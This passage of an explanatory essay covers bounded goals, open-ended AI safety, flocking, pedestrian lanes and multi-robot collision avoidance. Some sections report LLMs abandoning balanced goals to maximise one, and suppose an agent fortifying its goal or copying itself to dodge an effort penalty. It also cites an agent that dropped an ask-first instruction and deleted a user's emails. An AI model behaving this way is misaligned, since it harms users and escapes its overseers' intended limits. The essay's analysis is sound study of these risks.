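Another experiment had no set points. The model divided ten units between two goods at each step, with diminishing returns on both. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split, but from the eleventh step it put all ten units into the first good, and it ended with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. The log(1 + x) formula gives this split 12.0 points, against 12.8 for an even split of the same total. Both splits would be worth 1,230 if the amounts were added, so the model behaved as if returns did not diminish. Mentioning the need for balance in the instructions improved the results, but GPT-4o mini still abandoned one good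 completely in at least one run.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the failures look like those of a runaway maximiser and not like confusion. They suggest several causes, including a default towards maximising and a tendency of models to imitate their own recent actions. The sequence 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 fits the second cause at least as well as the first, because training on text rewards models for continuing numerical patterns. In the paper they describe their results as evidence about behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism. Pihlakas and colleagues go further in their summary and suggest that the underlying mechanisms are still biased towards maximising a single objective, but the experiments can't establish this.

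The numbers also come from runs chosen to illustrate failures, and the paper gives no overall failure rates. The results are evidence that a clearly stated set point may fail to hold, but they are weaker evidence that current models would fail in the same way, because much more capable models have since appeared.

### Choosing a set point, and being sure of it

Somebody has to choose each set point. Twenty degrees is a reasonable temperature for a room, but few people could put a number on how much company an elderly person should have, or how much risk a delivery robot should take. A badly chosen number can also remove the bound. If a heater can only warm a room to 17 degrees, a set point of 20 keeps it running without stopping. In a system with several goals, the squared formula makes an unreachable set point more harmful. Reducing an error of 30 units by one unit is worth 59 points, even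 if the agent can hardly reduce it, so the agent may neglect goals that it could easily have met.

Even with a well-chosen set point, an agent can keep gaining by becoming more certain that it has reached it. Suppose an agent must have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. It has counted them once and is 90 per cent sure that there are 100. Its expected score is 0.9, and if every recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the next three recounts add 0.09, 0.009 and 0.0009, and the gains never reach zero. The agent might go on to buy better cameras or build a fortress around the bin, for the same reason that the parked robot retreated into a cupboard.

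A penalty for effort stops this if it is part of the score. If each recount lowers the score by 0.001, the agent stops after two, because the penalty for a third would exceed the gain. But the agent could still make a copy of itself without the penalty and leave the counting to the copy. To prevent that, the designer has to treat the copy's effort and side effects as the agent's own, which requires defining in advance what counts as a helper.

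SatisfIA's approach suggests another answer, since it allows the aspiration to be a probability or a range. An agent could aim for a chance of success between 99 and 99.9 per cent. Once it estimated that its chance was in that range, another recount would bring it no closer to its goal. This depends on the accuracy of the agent's model, because an agent that wrongly estimates that it has reached 99 per cent will stop too early.

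### Novelty that an observer can learn from

A formal definition of the third sense comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of outputs, which they call artifacts, and an observer tries to predict later ones from those already seen. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

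- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is some T′ after T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at any point, harder outputs are always still to come.
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later output easier to predict.

Two imaginary televisions show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first shows random noise. The observer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, after which nothing on the screen becomes harder to predict, so the television stops being novel. The second switches from time to time to an arbitrary new kind of noise. It keeps surprising the observer, but it isn't learnable, because watching the earlier kinds of noise doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

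Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who is watching. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. It would be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could not learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them. It also matters how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept acquiring new skills for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

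By this definition, an avoidance rule does not make a system open-ended. A robot that circles a room forever without touching anything has no target, but an observer who has learned the circle can predict its later movements. A system with a definite target can still be open-ended. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, was trained to win games. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for human observers because it kept finding strategies that experts did not expect, and the experts improved by studying them.

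### Whether novelty can be safe

The safety debate about such systems began with a tension between creativity and control. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether anyone could control an open-ended system's creativity productively and predictably.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, derive part of the safety problem from the definition of open-endedness. However much an inspector has learned by time t, the novelty condition guarantees that some later outputs will be harder to predict. They call an output acceptably safe if its expected harm, given what the observer knows at time t, is no greater than some threshold ε. An inspection does not guarantee safety if one output passes this test and a later one exceeds the threshold. People therefore have to keep checking safety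 while the system runs.

The argument shows only that a certificate can expire. For example, a program that invents ever stranger chess problems satisfies the novelty condition but harms nobody. Sheth and colleagues accept a similar point about alignment, meaning that a system's behaviour agrees with human values. They note that their formula for alignment failure does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

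Sheth and colleagues' real cases are weaker evidence than their formal argument. In one, an agent built with the OpenClaw software ran out of working memory, discarded an instruction to ask first, and as a result began deleting a user's emails. The failure was serious, but the agent was still carrying out its task, and the search for novelty played no part. Sheth and colleagues also hold that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. They point to OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 entries within 60 days of launch. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Ordinary software can also outgrow its security, so the case does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

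The main reply is that novelty makes these systems useful. Hughes and colleagues argue that a system cannot discover new knowledge if it never goes beyond what people have recorded. Their examples include POET, a program that trains simulated agents on obstacle courses while the courses evolve. POET sometimes moves an agent from one course to another, and agents moved this way have learned to cross terrain that they could not learn to cross by training on it directly.

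Hughes and colleagues add that usefulness and safety partly coincide. If a system's outputs become too complicated for people to follow, people can no longer supervise it. They also can't learn from it, so by definition it is no longer open-ended for them. Developers therefore have a reason besides safety to keep the outputs intelligible. But intelligible outputs can still be misused, such as a recipe for a poison.

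Sheth and colleagues grant that open-ended search can be valuable, even for safety, since it can generate varied tests that expose weaknesses in other systems. They would allow it more freedom in art and games than in science or robotics. They are less clear about timing. They say developers must address the risks before further development, but in answering critics they deny wanting to constrain development broadly.

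They also suggest giving such systems unbreakable rules, which would work much like avoidance rules. These suit a search for novelty because they forbid certain outputs and leave the rest of the search open. But people have to write the rules in advance, and the novelty condition guarantees that some later outputs will be harder to foresee than any the people writing them had in mind.

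## How fixed avoidance rules produce group patterns

Fixed rules can also have results that are hard to foresee. When many agents follow the same few rules, the group can form flocks, lanes or rings that aren't specified in any rule. This is emergence as defined earlier, but philosophers distinguish between weak and strong emergence, which are very different claims about the world.

### Weak and strong emergence

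In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a pattern weakly emergent if it follows from the rules of the parts and the conditions they are in, but can be derived only by simulation. To learn what the system does at step 1,000, someone has to work through the steps before it.

The philosopher David Chalmers defined strong emergence in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006). A phenomenon is strongly emergent if it arises from the parts but nobody could deduce it from the facts about them, even in principle and with unlimited computing power. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case.

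Simulated flocks and crowds are at most weakly emergent. A computer produces them by applying the rules repeatedly, so each run is a derivation of the pattern from the rules. Real crowds are harder to study because people are complicated, but none of the research on crowd patterns discussed below relies on strong emergence.

This matters for designers, because an accurate simulation can reveal a weakly emergent result in advance but not a strongly emergent one.

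### Reynolds's flock

The best-known example is a program for animating birds. Scripting the path of every bird in a flock by hand is tedious, and it is difficult to keep so many paths from crossing. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, instead gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules and let the boids interact. They are the same rules as those of the simulated fish school described earlier, but Reynolds ranked them. From highest priority to lowest, they are:

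1. Collision avoidance: avoid hitting nearby flockmates.
2. Velocity matching: try to fly at the same speed and in the same direction as nearby flockmates.
3. Flock centring: try to stay close to nearby flockmates.

"Nearby" means inside a sphere around the boid, and closer flockmates have more influence. In an early version, attraction and repulsion were proportional to distance, as with a spring, and the flock bounced. Reynolds then made this influence fall with the square of the distance, which gave smoother motion and agreed with measurements of schooling fish.

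Flock centring pulls a boid towards the centre of its neighbours rather than the centre of the whole flock. The pull is weak deep inside the flock, where a boid has neighbours on all sides and is already near their centre, and strong at the edge, where all its neighbours are on one side. An earlier version used the centre of the whole flock, which oddly made widely scattered boids all converge on one point at the same time. The local rule also lets a flock split around an obstacle, because a boid that stays close to its neighbours is unaffected when the rest of the flock turns the other way.

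Each rule produces an acceleration, and the program has to combine the three. Reynolds first took a weighted average, which worked reasonably well in ordinary flight but badly in emergencies. If a boid is flying at a wall and one rule turns it left while another turns it right, the two accelerations nearly cancel and the boid may hit the wall. Averaging two safe courses can also produce a collision. For a boid flying between skyscrapers on a street grid, north and east may both be clear while north-east leads into a building.

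Reynolds set a fixed limit on each boid's total acceleration. The program adds the acceleration needed for collision avoidance first, then velocity matching, then flock centring, until it reaches the limit. It trims the last acceleration to fit and drops any others. A boid close to an obstacle may therefore briefly stop keeping up with its flock.

Only the program's starting conditions are random, and Reynolds could repeat those exactly. He still did not know in advance how a run would go. He enjoyed the surprises at first, but less as deadlines approached, and he spent a lot of time trying to get flocks to move as he intended.

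### One step of the calculation

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the way the rules combine. A bird is at rest at (0, 0), where the first coordinate is distance east and the second is distance north. One neighbour is at (1, 0), heading north, and another is at (0, 2), heading east.

- Separation: each neighbour at position r contributes −r/|r|², which points away from the neighbour and weakens with distance. The neighbours contribute (−1, 0) and (0, −0.5), which add up to (−1, −0.5).
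- Alignment: the headings are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and their mean is (0.5, 0.5).
- Cohesion: the mean position of the neighbours is (0.5, 1).

With equal weights, the sum is (0, 1), so the bird heads due north, straight towards its second neighbour's current position. If separation has twice the weight, the sum is (−1, 0.5), and the bird heads mostly west.

Reynolds's priority method produces different results. It first caps each acceleration at one unit, so separation becomes (−0.89, −0.45) and cohesion becomes (0.45, 0.89). The result then depends on the limit on total acceleration.

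| How the accelerations combine | Result | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | (0, 1) | North |
| Sum, separation doubled | (−1, 0.5) | West-north-west |
| Priority, budget of 3 | (0.05, 0.95) | Almost north |
| Priority, budget of 1.5 | (−0.54, −0.09) | Almost west |
| Priority, budget of 1 | (−0.89, −0.45) | West-south-west |

The bird follows the same three rules whatever its acceleration limit. With a limit of 3 units, all three accelerations fit. With 1.5, separation uses one unit, alignment gets the remaining half unit, and cohesion gets nothing. With 1, separation uses the whole unit, so the bird only moves away from its neighbours.

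The rules as stated in English don't include weights or a budget, so a programmer has to choose them, just as someone had to decide what counted as a collision in the corridor. If the programmer adjusts these numbers until the simulation produces a convincing flock, part of the pattern comes from those adjustments.

### Whether the flock comes from avoidance

One could object that boids don't show what an avoidance rule can do, because two of their three rules more or less describe a flock. Reynolds defines a flock as a group with "polarized, noncolliding, aggregate motion", where "polarized" means that the members face the same way. Velocity matching makes the motion polarized, collision avoidance makes it noncolliding, and flock centring makes it aggregate. Because the rules apply only between neighbours, it is still notable, though not surprising, that thousands of boids end up moving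 together.

Velocity matching can prevent collisions, but this doesn't support the thesis, which requires avoidance to produce alignment. A rule against collisions doesn't make boids line up, because boids that fly away from one another don't collide either. Velocity matching helps with avoidance because two boids flying at the same velocity keep the same distance between them. Reynolds describes velocity matching as a predictive version of collision avoidance, and *A Minimal Model for Emergent Collective Behaviors in Autonomous Robotic Multi-Agent Systems* (Jond, 2025) cites a proof that in some flocking models it prevents collisions without any added repulsion.

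Flocking doesn't require collision avoidance. Jond points out that two standard models of flocking, the Vicsek model and the Cucker–Smale model, don't include it. In the Vicsek model, particles move at constant speed, and each takes the average direction of the particles near it, with some random error. When the error is small enough, the particles end up moving in roughly the same direction.

Avoidance does not seem to be enough for flocking either. When Reynolds started his boids too close together, they first burst outwards. With only the avoidance rule, they would presumably have kept going until they were out of one another's range.

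Boids provide some evidence about what happens without a target, since none of the three rules gives the flock a destination. Reynolds reports that a flock on its own tends to reach a steady state and become "rather sterile". Obstacles make its motion look more complex, and he suggests that the complexity of real flocks may come largely from their surroundings, much as Simon suggested for the ant. To send the flock somewhere for a film scene, he had to add a "migratory urge", which steers every boid towards a chosen point or in a chosen direction.

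### Lanes in pedestrian crowds

A better test needs agents with no instruction to line up or stay together. People who walk along a corridor in opposite directions often sort themselves into lanes, and Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics*, reproduced this with very little machinery. They treat a walker as if forces were acting on them, although the "forces" stand for the walker's own motivation and not for physical pushes. In the version they simulated, a walker's acceleration is

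(v₀e − v)/τ + repulsion from other people + repulsion from walls

where v is the walker's present velocity, e is the direction of the destination, v₀ is the speed the walker prefers, and τ is the time the walker takes to get back up to that speed. Helbing and Molnár set the average preferred speed at 1.34 metres per second and τ at half a second, so a typical walker who has stopped sets off again at about 2.7 metres per second squared.

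The repulsion falls off quickly with distance. With their numbers, the repulsion from a stationary person r metres away is 7e^(−r/0.3), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. It is 2.6 metres per second squared at 30 centimetres, 0.95 at 60 centimetres and 0.13 at 1.2 metres. A walker heading straight for a stationary person would stop about 29 centimetres away, where the repulsion cancels the drive towards the destination. The repulsion from a moving person reaches further in the direction that person is walking, to leave room for the next step. People outside the walker's field of view repel the walker half as strongly.

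The full model also includes attraction, for example to friends or shop windows, and random variation in behaviour. Helbing and Molnár left both out of these simulations, so the walkers had only a destination and a tendency to keep their distance from people and walls. They entered at random positions at both ends of the walkway. Above a certain density, they formed lanes, with four in a walkway 10 metres wide and 50 metres long. At 0.3 people per square metre, the average number of lanes rose with the width W in metres as 0.36W + 0.59, which gives about two lanes at 5 metres and nearly eight at 20.

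The lanes form because walkers who meet oncoming people step aside repeatedly until, by chance, they end up behind someone going the same way. There they meet few oncoming people, so they rarely have to step aside again. The same process sorts people walking in the opposite direction. The lanes break up near the ends of the walkway, where new walkers enter at random positions.

In this model, lanes form only when walkers have both a destination and repulsion from one another. Without repulsion, they would pass straight through one another and stay mixed. If they had no destination, v₀ would be zero and the first term would act as a brake, so they would move apart and stop. Neither part of the model includes an instruction to follow anyone or to treat people differently according to which way they are going. The objection that held for the flock, that the pattern was written into the rules,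 therefore does not apply to lanes.

But every walker has a target, so the avoidance rule alone does not produce lanes. The target determines where a walker ends up, while the side on which they pass others and whom they walk behind depend on how they avoid the other walkers.

Helbing and Molnár also simulated two groups trying to go through a narrow door in opposite directions. Once one person got through, others going the same way could follow easily. After some time, the pressure of the waiting group stopped the stream, and that group began to go through instead. The direction could change several times, so the groups appeared to take turns, although the model contains no rule about turns.

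### When lanes give way to disorder

A simulation can produce lanes without revealing which feature of an encounter is responsible. As late as 2023, the mathematician Tim Rogers said in Physics World's *Scientists Explain Why People in Crowds Sometimes Form Orderly Lanes* that there was still no consensus about the physical origin of lanes. Bacik, Bacik and Rogers (2023), in *Lane Nucleation in Complex Active Flows*, proposed a theory for thin crowds, in which people nearly always meet two at a time. Each walker moves in a straight line at their preferred velocity, and each encounter adds a small displacement:

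change in position = velocity × time + sum of the displacements from encounters

Each encounter displaces a walker backward, because she slows down, and sideways, because she steps aside. The size of the displacement depends on how far off-centre the two people are as they approach. Suppose a walker meets six oncoming people slightly to her left and four slightly to her right, and each encounter moves her 10 centimetres away from the other person. She ends up 20 centimetres further right, where there are fewer oncoming people. Over many encounters, this drift makes a small imbalance grow. But encounters also scatter people at random, which mixes the crowd again. Lanes form if the drift is stronger than the scattering.

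The theory also predicts lanes that do not run parallel to the flow. Science News reports that two groups crossing at right angles form lanes that move sideways, like the stripes on a barber's pole. If everyone is told to pass on the right, the crowd forms several lanes instead of two, and they run at an angle to the direction people want to go, which slows everyone down.

In these cases, everyone in a group wants to go the same way, but people on a busy square head in many directions. *Order–Disorder Transition in Multidirectional Crowds* (Bacik, Sobota and colleagues, 2025) examines how much directions can vary before lanes break down. It considers two groups walking roughly towards each other and uses γ for the standard deviation of directions within each group. If γ is zero, everyone in a group walks exactly parallel.

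They then started from a perfectly mixed crowd, added a faint pattern of lanes, and calculated whether the pattern would grow or fade. When people are represented as hard spheres that cannot overlap, the pattern grows only if γ is below about 13 degrees. This threshold hardly changed with soft spheres or other distributions of directions, but it did depend on how quickly people dodge. If people dodge very fast, even a slight spread of directions prevents lanes, while slow dodging makes lanes more robust.

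To test the prediction, the researchers marked out an area of 8 by 6 metres in a gymnasium and divided each short side into five gates. Two groups of volunteers, 83 and 70 people, took part in 45 trials. The researchers gave each volunteer a card with an entry gate and an exit gate, and told them only to walk from one to the other and avoid touching anyone. The volunteers did not know the purpose of the study, or that the trials switched between five scenarios with different spreads of direction. If the gates were equally wide, the path to the gate next to the one directly opposite was about 8.5 degrees off straight across, and the path to the gate after that was about 17 degrees off.

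To measure order, Bacik and colleagues divided the floor into strips and counted the people walking each way. For a strip with n₊ people going one way and n₋ going the other, they calculated

((n₊ − n₋)/(n₊ + n₋))²

and averaged it over the strips. It is 1 if everyone in a strip walks the same way and 0 if the strip is evenly divided. A completely mixed crowd would not score zero, however. If a strip contains two people with random directions, they walk the same way half the time, so the average score is 0.5. The researchers therefore subtracted the score that the same crowd would have if its directions were shuffled at random.

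The corrected score fell as the spread of directions increased and reached zero at a spread of about 16 degrees. People walked about 30 per cent more slowly in the disordered crowds than in lanes. The strips that showed the strongest pattern implied an effective body width of about 0.6 metres, roughly the width of a person's shoulders.

The agreement between 13 and 16 degrees is good for a theory that represents people as hard spheres, especially since nobody had measured the displacements for real pedestrians. But the experiment had only five scenarios, so it could locate the threshold only roughly. The crowds were also thin, rarely above 0.4 people per square metre. Lanes are harder to form in dense crowds, where several people have to manoeuvre at once, and the crowd may jam. In very sparse crowds, people may leave before lanes develop.

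Even when lanes form, they can bring less benefit than the simulations suggest. *Traffic Instabilities in Self-Organized Pedestrian Crowds* (2012) reports experiments in a ring-shaped corridor in which differences between walkers undermined the advantage of walking in lanes.

Bedau's condition for calling a pattern weakly emergent is that it can be derived only by simulation. Lane formation in thin crowds does not meet this condition, because Bacik and colleagues worked out whether lanes would form without simulating any walker's path. Predicting where each lane will run does take a simulation, because that depends on who enters where.

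### Adding avoidance to other rules

Pedestrian models include avoidance from the start. Another way to test what avoidance contributes is to add it to a system that already works without it. Giardini, Hardy and da Cunha (2024) did this in *Evolving Neural Networks Reveal Emergent Collective Behavior from Minimal Agent Interactions*, using 100 to 200 simulated agents that moved at a constant speed. A small neural network controlled which way each agent turned, based on the positions of up to six nearest neighbours within its field of view.

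The networks started out random and then evolved. An agent scored higher the closer it stayed to its neighbours. At intervals, the program chose two agents, favouring high scorers, and combined their networks. It made small random changes to the result and gave it to the agent with the lowest score. The score included no term for direction, lanes or flocks. A separate part of the program handled collisions by keeping an agent in place if its next move would bring it too close to another.

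One simple score led the groups to form single lanes, several lanes, dense flocks, sparse flocks, travelling bands or loose swarms, depending on the noise, the field of view and how sharply the agents could turn. Giardini and colleagues report that without collision handling, flocks and lanes formed only when something outside the group disturbed the agents.

A likely reason is that the score has no upper limit as the distance between agents shrinks to zero. If agents can overlap, they score best by piling up on one spot. If they cannot overlap but must keep moving and stay close, travelling in the same direction is a good solution. Giardini and colleagues did not test this explanation, which is inferred from the set-up.

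The result weakly supports the claim that avoidance can produce complexity. Giardini and colleagues mention it only briefly and show no data from runs without collision handling. The program also blocked moves that would have caused a collision, so the agents did not learn to avoid one another. Like boids, the agents had a reason to stay together.

Avoidance can also spoil a pattern. *The Impact of Catastrophic Collisions and Collision Avoidance on a Swarming Behavior* (Taylor and Nowzari, 2021) starts with simulated agents that move at a steady speed towards where the others were a moment earlier. If the agents have no physical size, they form a ring. Sometimes some circle clockwise and others anticlockwise, passing through one another where real robots would crash.

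Taylor and Nowzari gave the agents bodies, treated every collision as fatal, and tried four methods of avoidance. One method pushes agents apart, another steers them sideways, and the other two restrict them to movements that should be safe. When two agents meet exactly head-on, the steering method has no basis for choosing which way to turn, so the designers added a rule to turn left. Taylor and Nowzari put considerable effort into tuning each method, but all four still interfered with the ring.

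Avoidance can create order or disrupt it, depending on the setting. In a corridor, it separates people going in opposite directions, which lets them walk faster. In a ring with traffic in both directions, it disrupts the pattern, which depends on agents passing through one another.

### What the models show about real animals

Reynolds judged his simulated flock largely by eye. Many viewers recognised it at once as a flock, and it agreed with some statistics from studies of real flocks and schools, but he acknowledged that its validity was hard to measure objectively. He also thought it was a better model of a fish school or a herd than of a flock of birds, because fish in murky water and animals in the middle of a herd can see only what is close to them, while birds can see a long way.

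A turn usually starts with one bird and spreads through the flock in a wave. Reynolds cites measurements showing that this wave travels three times as fast as the birds' startle reactions would allow. The biologist Wayne Potts suggested that the birds see the wave coming and time their own turn to match, as dancers in a chorus line do. A boid that responds only to flockmates within a fixed radius cannot anticipate the wave in this way.

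Boids may also choose their neighbours in the wrong way. Giardini and colleagues gave their agents six neighbours because a field study had found that birds respond to their nearest six or seven flockmates, however far away those are. A boid instead responds to every flockmate inside its sphere. If the distances between flock members double, a bird still responds to six or seven others, but a boid has only about an eighth as many flockmates in its sphere, so it may lose contact with the flock when a bird would not.

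A convincing simulated flock shows that its rules are sufficient to produce flocking, but birds may use different rules, since other rules can produce a similar flock. Reynolds suggested testing theories of flocking by comparing simulated motion with natural motion, which would help only where the theories predict different motion. The simulation also cannot explain why birds flock, since boids stay together only because Reynolds gave them a rule to do so. He lists protection from predators, a wider search for food and better chances of mating as likely reasons for flocking in nature.

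Crowd models have the same limitation. Researchers often use lane formation to check a new model, and *Simulation of Collision Avoidance Behavior in Crowd Movement by Data-Driven Approach* (2026) reports simulated lanes almost as orderly as those in controlled experiments. But models based on social forces or hard spheres also produce lanes, so lane formation is weak evidence that a model captures how people avoid one another. The 13-degree threshold was a harder test, because the crowd in the gymnasium could have stayed in lanes well beyond it.

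## How mutual avoidance goes wrong

A pedestrian can avoid a lamp post by stepping aside, because the lamp post stays where it is. If she steps aside for another pedestrian, he may step the same way and block her again. Whether her move works depends on his. As with the two robots in the corridor, a rule against contact doesn't determine who gives way.

Suppose two people meet head-on on a narrow pavement and each chooses left or right at random. They pass if both go to their own left or both to their own right. Otherwise they end up face to face again. Each try has a 1 in 2 chance of success, so the chance that they are still stuck after five tries is 1 in 32. If both follow a convention, such as keeping left, they pass at the first try.

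Without luck or a convention, two agents can keep swerving back and forth, which engineers call oscillation. Agents can also deadlock, meaning they block one another and none can proceed without breaking its rule.

### Two robots that swerve together

Many robots avoid moving objects by calculating a velocity obstacle, the set of velocities at which the robot would hit the object if the object kept its present speed and direction. The robot then chooses the velocity outside this set that is closest to its preferred velocity.

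Two round robots, A and B, each have a radius of half a metre. Their centres are 10 metres apart, and each is heading straight for the other at 1 metre per second, so they would meet in about five seconds. Their centres must stay at least a metre apart to avoid a collision, which either robot can ensure by moving sideways at about 0.2 metres per second. Both robots run the same program, and each swerves to its own left.

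| Moment | A's sideways speed | B's sideways speed | What each robot calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Straight on leads to a collision, and a swerve of 0.2 avoids it |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | The other robot's swerve is enough, so straight on is clear |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Straight on leads to a collision again |

Each robot's calculation is correct if the other keeps its velocity, but both robots change velocity in response to their calculations. They weave towards each other, and the swerve they need grows as the distance shrinks and is already 0.4 metres per second at 5 metres.

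### Half the correction each

The roboticists Jur van den Berg, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha proposed a remedy in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (2008). Each robot makes only half of the correction and assumes that the other robot will make the rest. If robot A's current velocity is v_A, it may choose a new velocity v′ only if 2v′ − v_A lies outside the velocity obstacle, so v′ is halfway between its current velocity and a safe one.

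In the example, each robot swerves at 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the two swerves together are just enough to avoid a collision. The method also stops the robots from swinging back. If A now tests the straight course, 2v′ − v_A has a sideways speed of −0.1, which cancels B's swerve and would lead to a collision. The straight course therefore stays forbidden until the robots have passed each other.

To pass each other, two robots must both turn to their own left or both to their own right. If they approach slightly off-centre, the shorter way round is on the same side for both. If they approach exactly head-on, neither way is shorter, so Taylor and Nowzari had to give their simulated agents a separate rule to turn left.

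With many robots, the half-corrections for different pairs can conflict. Van den Berg, Lin, Manocha and Stephen Guy dealt with this in *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011), which introduced ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance). For each pair, the program finds u, the smallest change in A's velocity relative to B that would keep the robots apart for the next τ seconds. A may then take any velocity v that satisfies

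(v − (v_A + u/2)) · n ≥ 0

where n is the direction that leads out of the forbidden set at the nearest point. The permitted velocities fill one side of a straight line, and every other robot nearby adds another such line. A takes the velocity closest to its preferred one that lies on the right side of all of them, which a computer can find very quickly. In a dense crowd there may be no such velocity. A then takes the one that violates the limits least, and the guarantee against collisions no longer holds.

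Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only safety, not liveness, so the robots may avoid colliding but never reach their goals. Suppose the two robots use ORCA and look four seconds ahead. They keep their speed and direction until the gap between their edges is 8 metres, which they would close in four seconds. Because they are exactly head-on, the smallest change that keeps a collision at least four seconds away is to brake slightly, not to turn. Each robot does half the braking, and from then on they close the gap at a rate of a quarter of its remaining length per second. The gap halves about every 2.8 seconds, so the robots creep towards each other without ever touching or passing.

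A slight misalignment breaks this symmetry, and real sensors introduce plenty of it. In simulation, programmers can add a tiny random amount to each robot's preferred velocity. This randomness helps on an open floor but not at a doorway wide enough for only one robot. One robot has to wait there, and dividing the correction equally determines how far each robot moves aside without settling which goes first.

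Priority rules can also cause deadlock. At a four-way stop in the United States, drivers who arrive together generally give way to the car on their right. If four cars arrive at once, all four have to wait. Drivers usually solve this by waving someone through.

Sharing the correction also assumes that the other party does its share. If B is a person who hasn't noticed robot A, A's first swerve of 0.1 leaves half of the correction undone. At each later calculation A adds half of what is still missing, so its sideways speed goes from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175. A ends up making nearly the whole correction, but later than it should have.

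### Robots that freeze in crowds

Many robots that work among people have the opposite problem, because they are programmed as if nobody will make room for them. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause called the result the freezing robot problem in 2010. A conventional planner predicts where each person will walk, treats those places as forbidden, and looks for a route through the remaining space. Once the crowd is dense enough, every way forward counts as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves even though a workable route usually exists.

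Uncertainty about people's movements makes this worse. Suppose a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide must stay half a metre from a person's predicted position, plus a margin of two standard deviations. If the standard deviation grows by 0.2 metres for each second the robot predicts ahead, the forbidden circle has a radius of 2.5 metres at five seconds, so a single pedestrian near the middle blocks the whole corridor.

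Some researchers therefore tried to limit the uncertainty, by improving models of how individuals walk or by capping the margin. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that uncertainty about individuals has little to do with freezing. Even if the planner knew exactly where everyone would walk, it would find no route for an 80-centimetre-wide robot through 60-centimetre gaps. A person of the same width would get through, because the others would shift a little. The forecast describes how the crowd would move without the robot, so it leaves out the room people would make for the robot.

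Trautman tested robot navigation planners in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during peak hours, recording 488 runs. A planner that treated people as independent of the robot behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best planner, which modelled cooperation. At densities approaching one person per square metre, the best planner performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

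Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, describe this as a six-month study and attribute the threefold loss of safety to the assumption of independence. But according to the thesis, Trautman's best planner also allowed for people having several possible destinations. The independent planner was unsafe only twice as often as his basic cooperative planner, which lacked that addition, so cooperation alone seems to account for a factor of about two. The planner meant to be cautious was still the less safe one, since a robot that halts or swerves without warning is hard for people to avoid.

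The remedy is to plan for the robot and the people together. In the form that Trautman and Patel study,

p(robot's path, people's paths) = ψ × p(robot's path) × p(people's paths)

where p is a probability and ψ is a factor that makes combinations of paths unlikely if they lead to a collision. The planner looks for the most probable combination and moves the robot along its part of it. If ψ were always 1, the formula would describe people and robots who ignore one another.

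In a simplified case, a robot and a person are heading for the same spot and need to move a total of 60 centimetres apart. If their deviations from their intended paths follow normal distributions, the most probable solution divides the 60 centimetres in proportion to the two variances. With equal variances, each moves 30 centimetres, as in van den Berg's method. If the person's variance is twice the robot's, the person moves 40 and the robot 20. If the person's variance is zero, the robot moves the full 60.

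Trautman and Patel call this variance "flexibility" and interpret it as willingness to compromise. The spread that blocked the corridor in the earlier calculation now counts as room the person might give up. This interpretation is questionable because a person whose path is hard to predict isn't necessarily willing to move. A small child is very unpredictable, and a robot that expected her to step aside would be dangerous. Trautman and Patel accept that flexibility may change during an encounter and that it is unclear how to measure the change.

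Joint planning also requires much more computation. If each of ten people can move in eight directions at every step, there are 8⁵⁰ combinations over five steps, or about 10⁴⁵. Trautman and Patel's program instead starts from a few likely sets of paths and improves them, which takes about 0.2 seconds on a laptop but may miss the best solution.

By 2017, models that included some interaction between the robot and people were common, and many used neural networks trained by reward. Trautman and Patel compared several methods in 242 runs on recordings of real pedestrians. The best of the trained networks was unsafe in 17 per cent of these runs, although it had caused no collisions in its developers' simulations. One of Trautman and Patel's own earlier methods, which had also caused no collisions in a simulator, was unsafe just as often. They attribute these results to simulated people who give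 way too easily. Their new method did about as well as the human pedestrians. But people in a recording can't respond to a robot, so this kind of test can't fully measure cooperation.

Trautman and Patel also report that van den Berg's 2008 method was among those that froze when Trautman examined it, even though it assumes that the other party will cooperate. Assuming some cooperation is therefore not enough, and they say very little is known about what form the assumption should take.

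### A jam without an obstacle

Agents can also get in one another's way when it is clear who has to yield. On a single-lane road, the driver behind is responsible for not hitting the car in front. Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues studied this situation in *Traffic Jams without Bottlenecks* (2008). They put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round, or about 10 metres of road per car, including its own length. They asked the drivers to follow the car ahead safely while trying to keep to about 30 kilometres per hour.

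The track had no junctions, obstacles or lane changes. The cars flowed smoothly at first, but small differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop. The jam travelled backwards round the ring at about 20 kilometres per hour, as cars at the front drove off and others arrived at the back.

A model that Sugiyama had earlier helped to develop explains how this happens. A car's acceleration is

a(V(h) − v)

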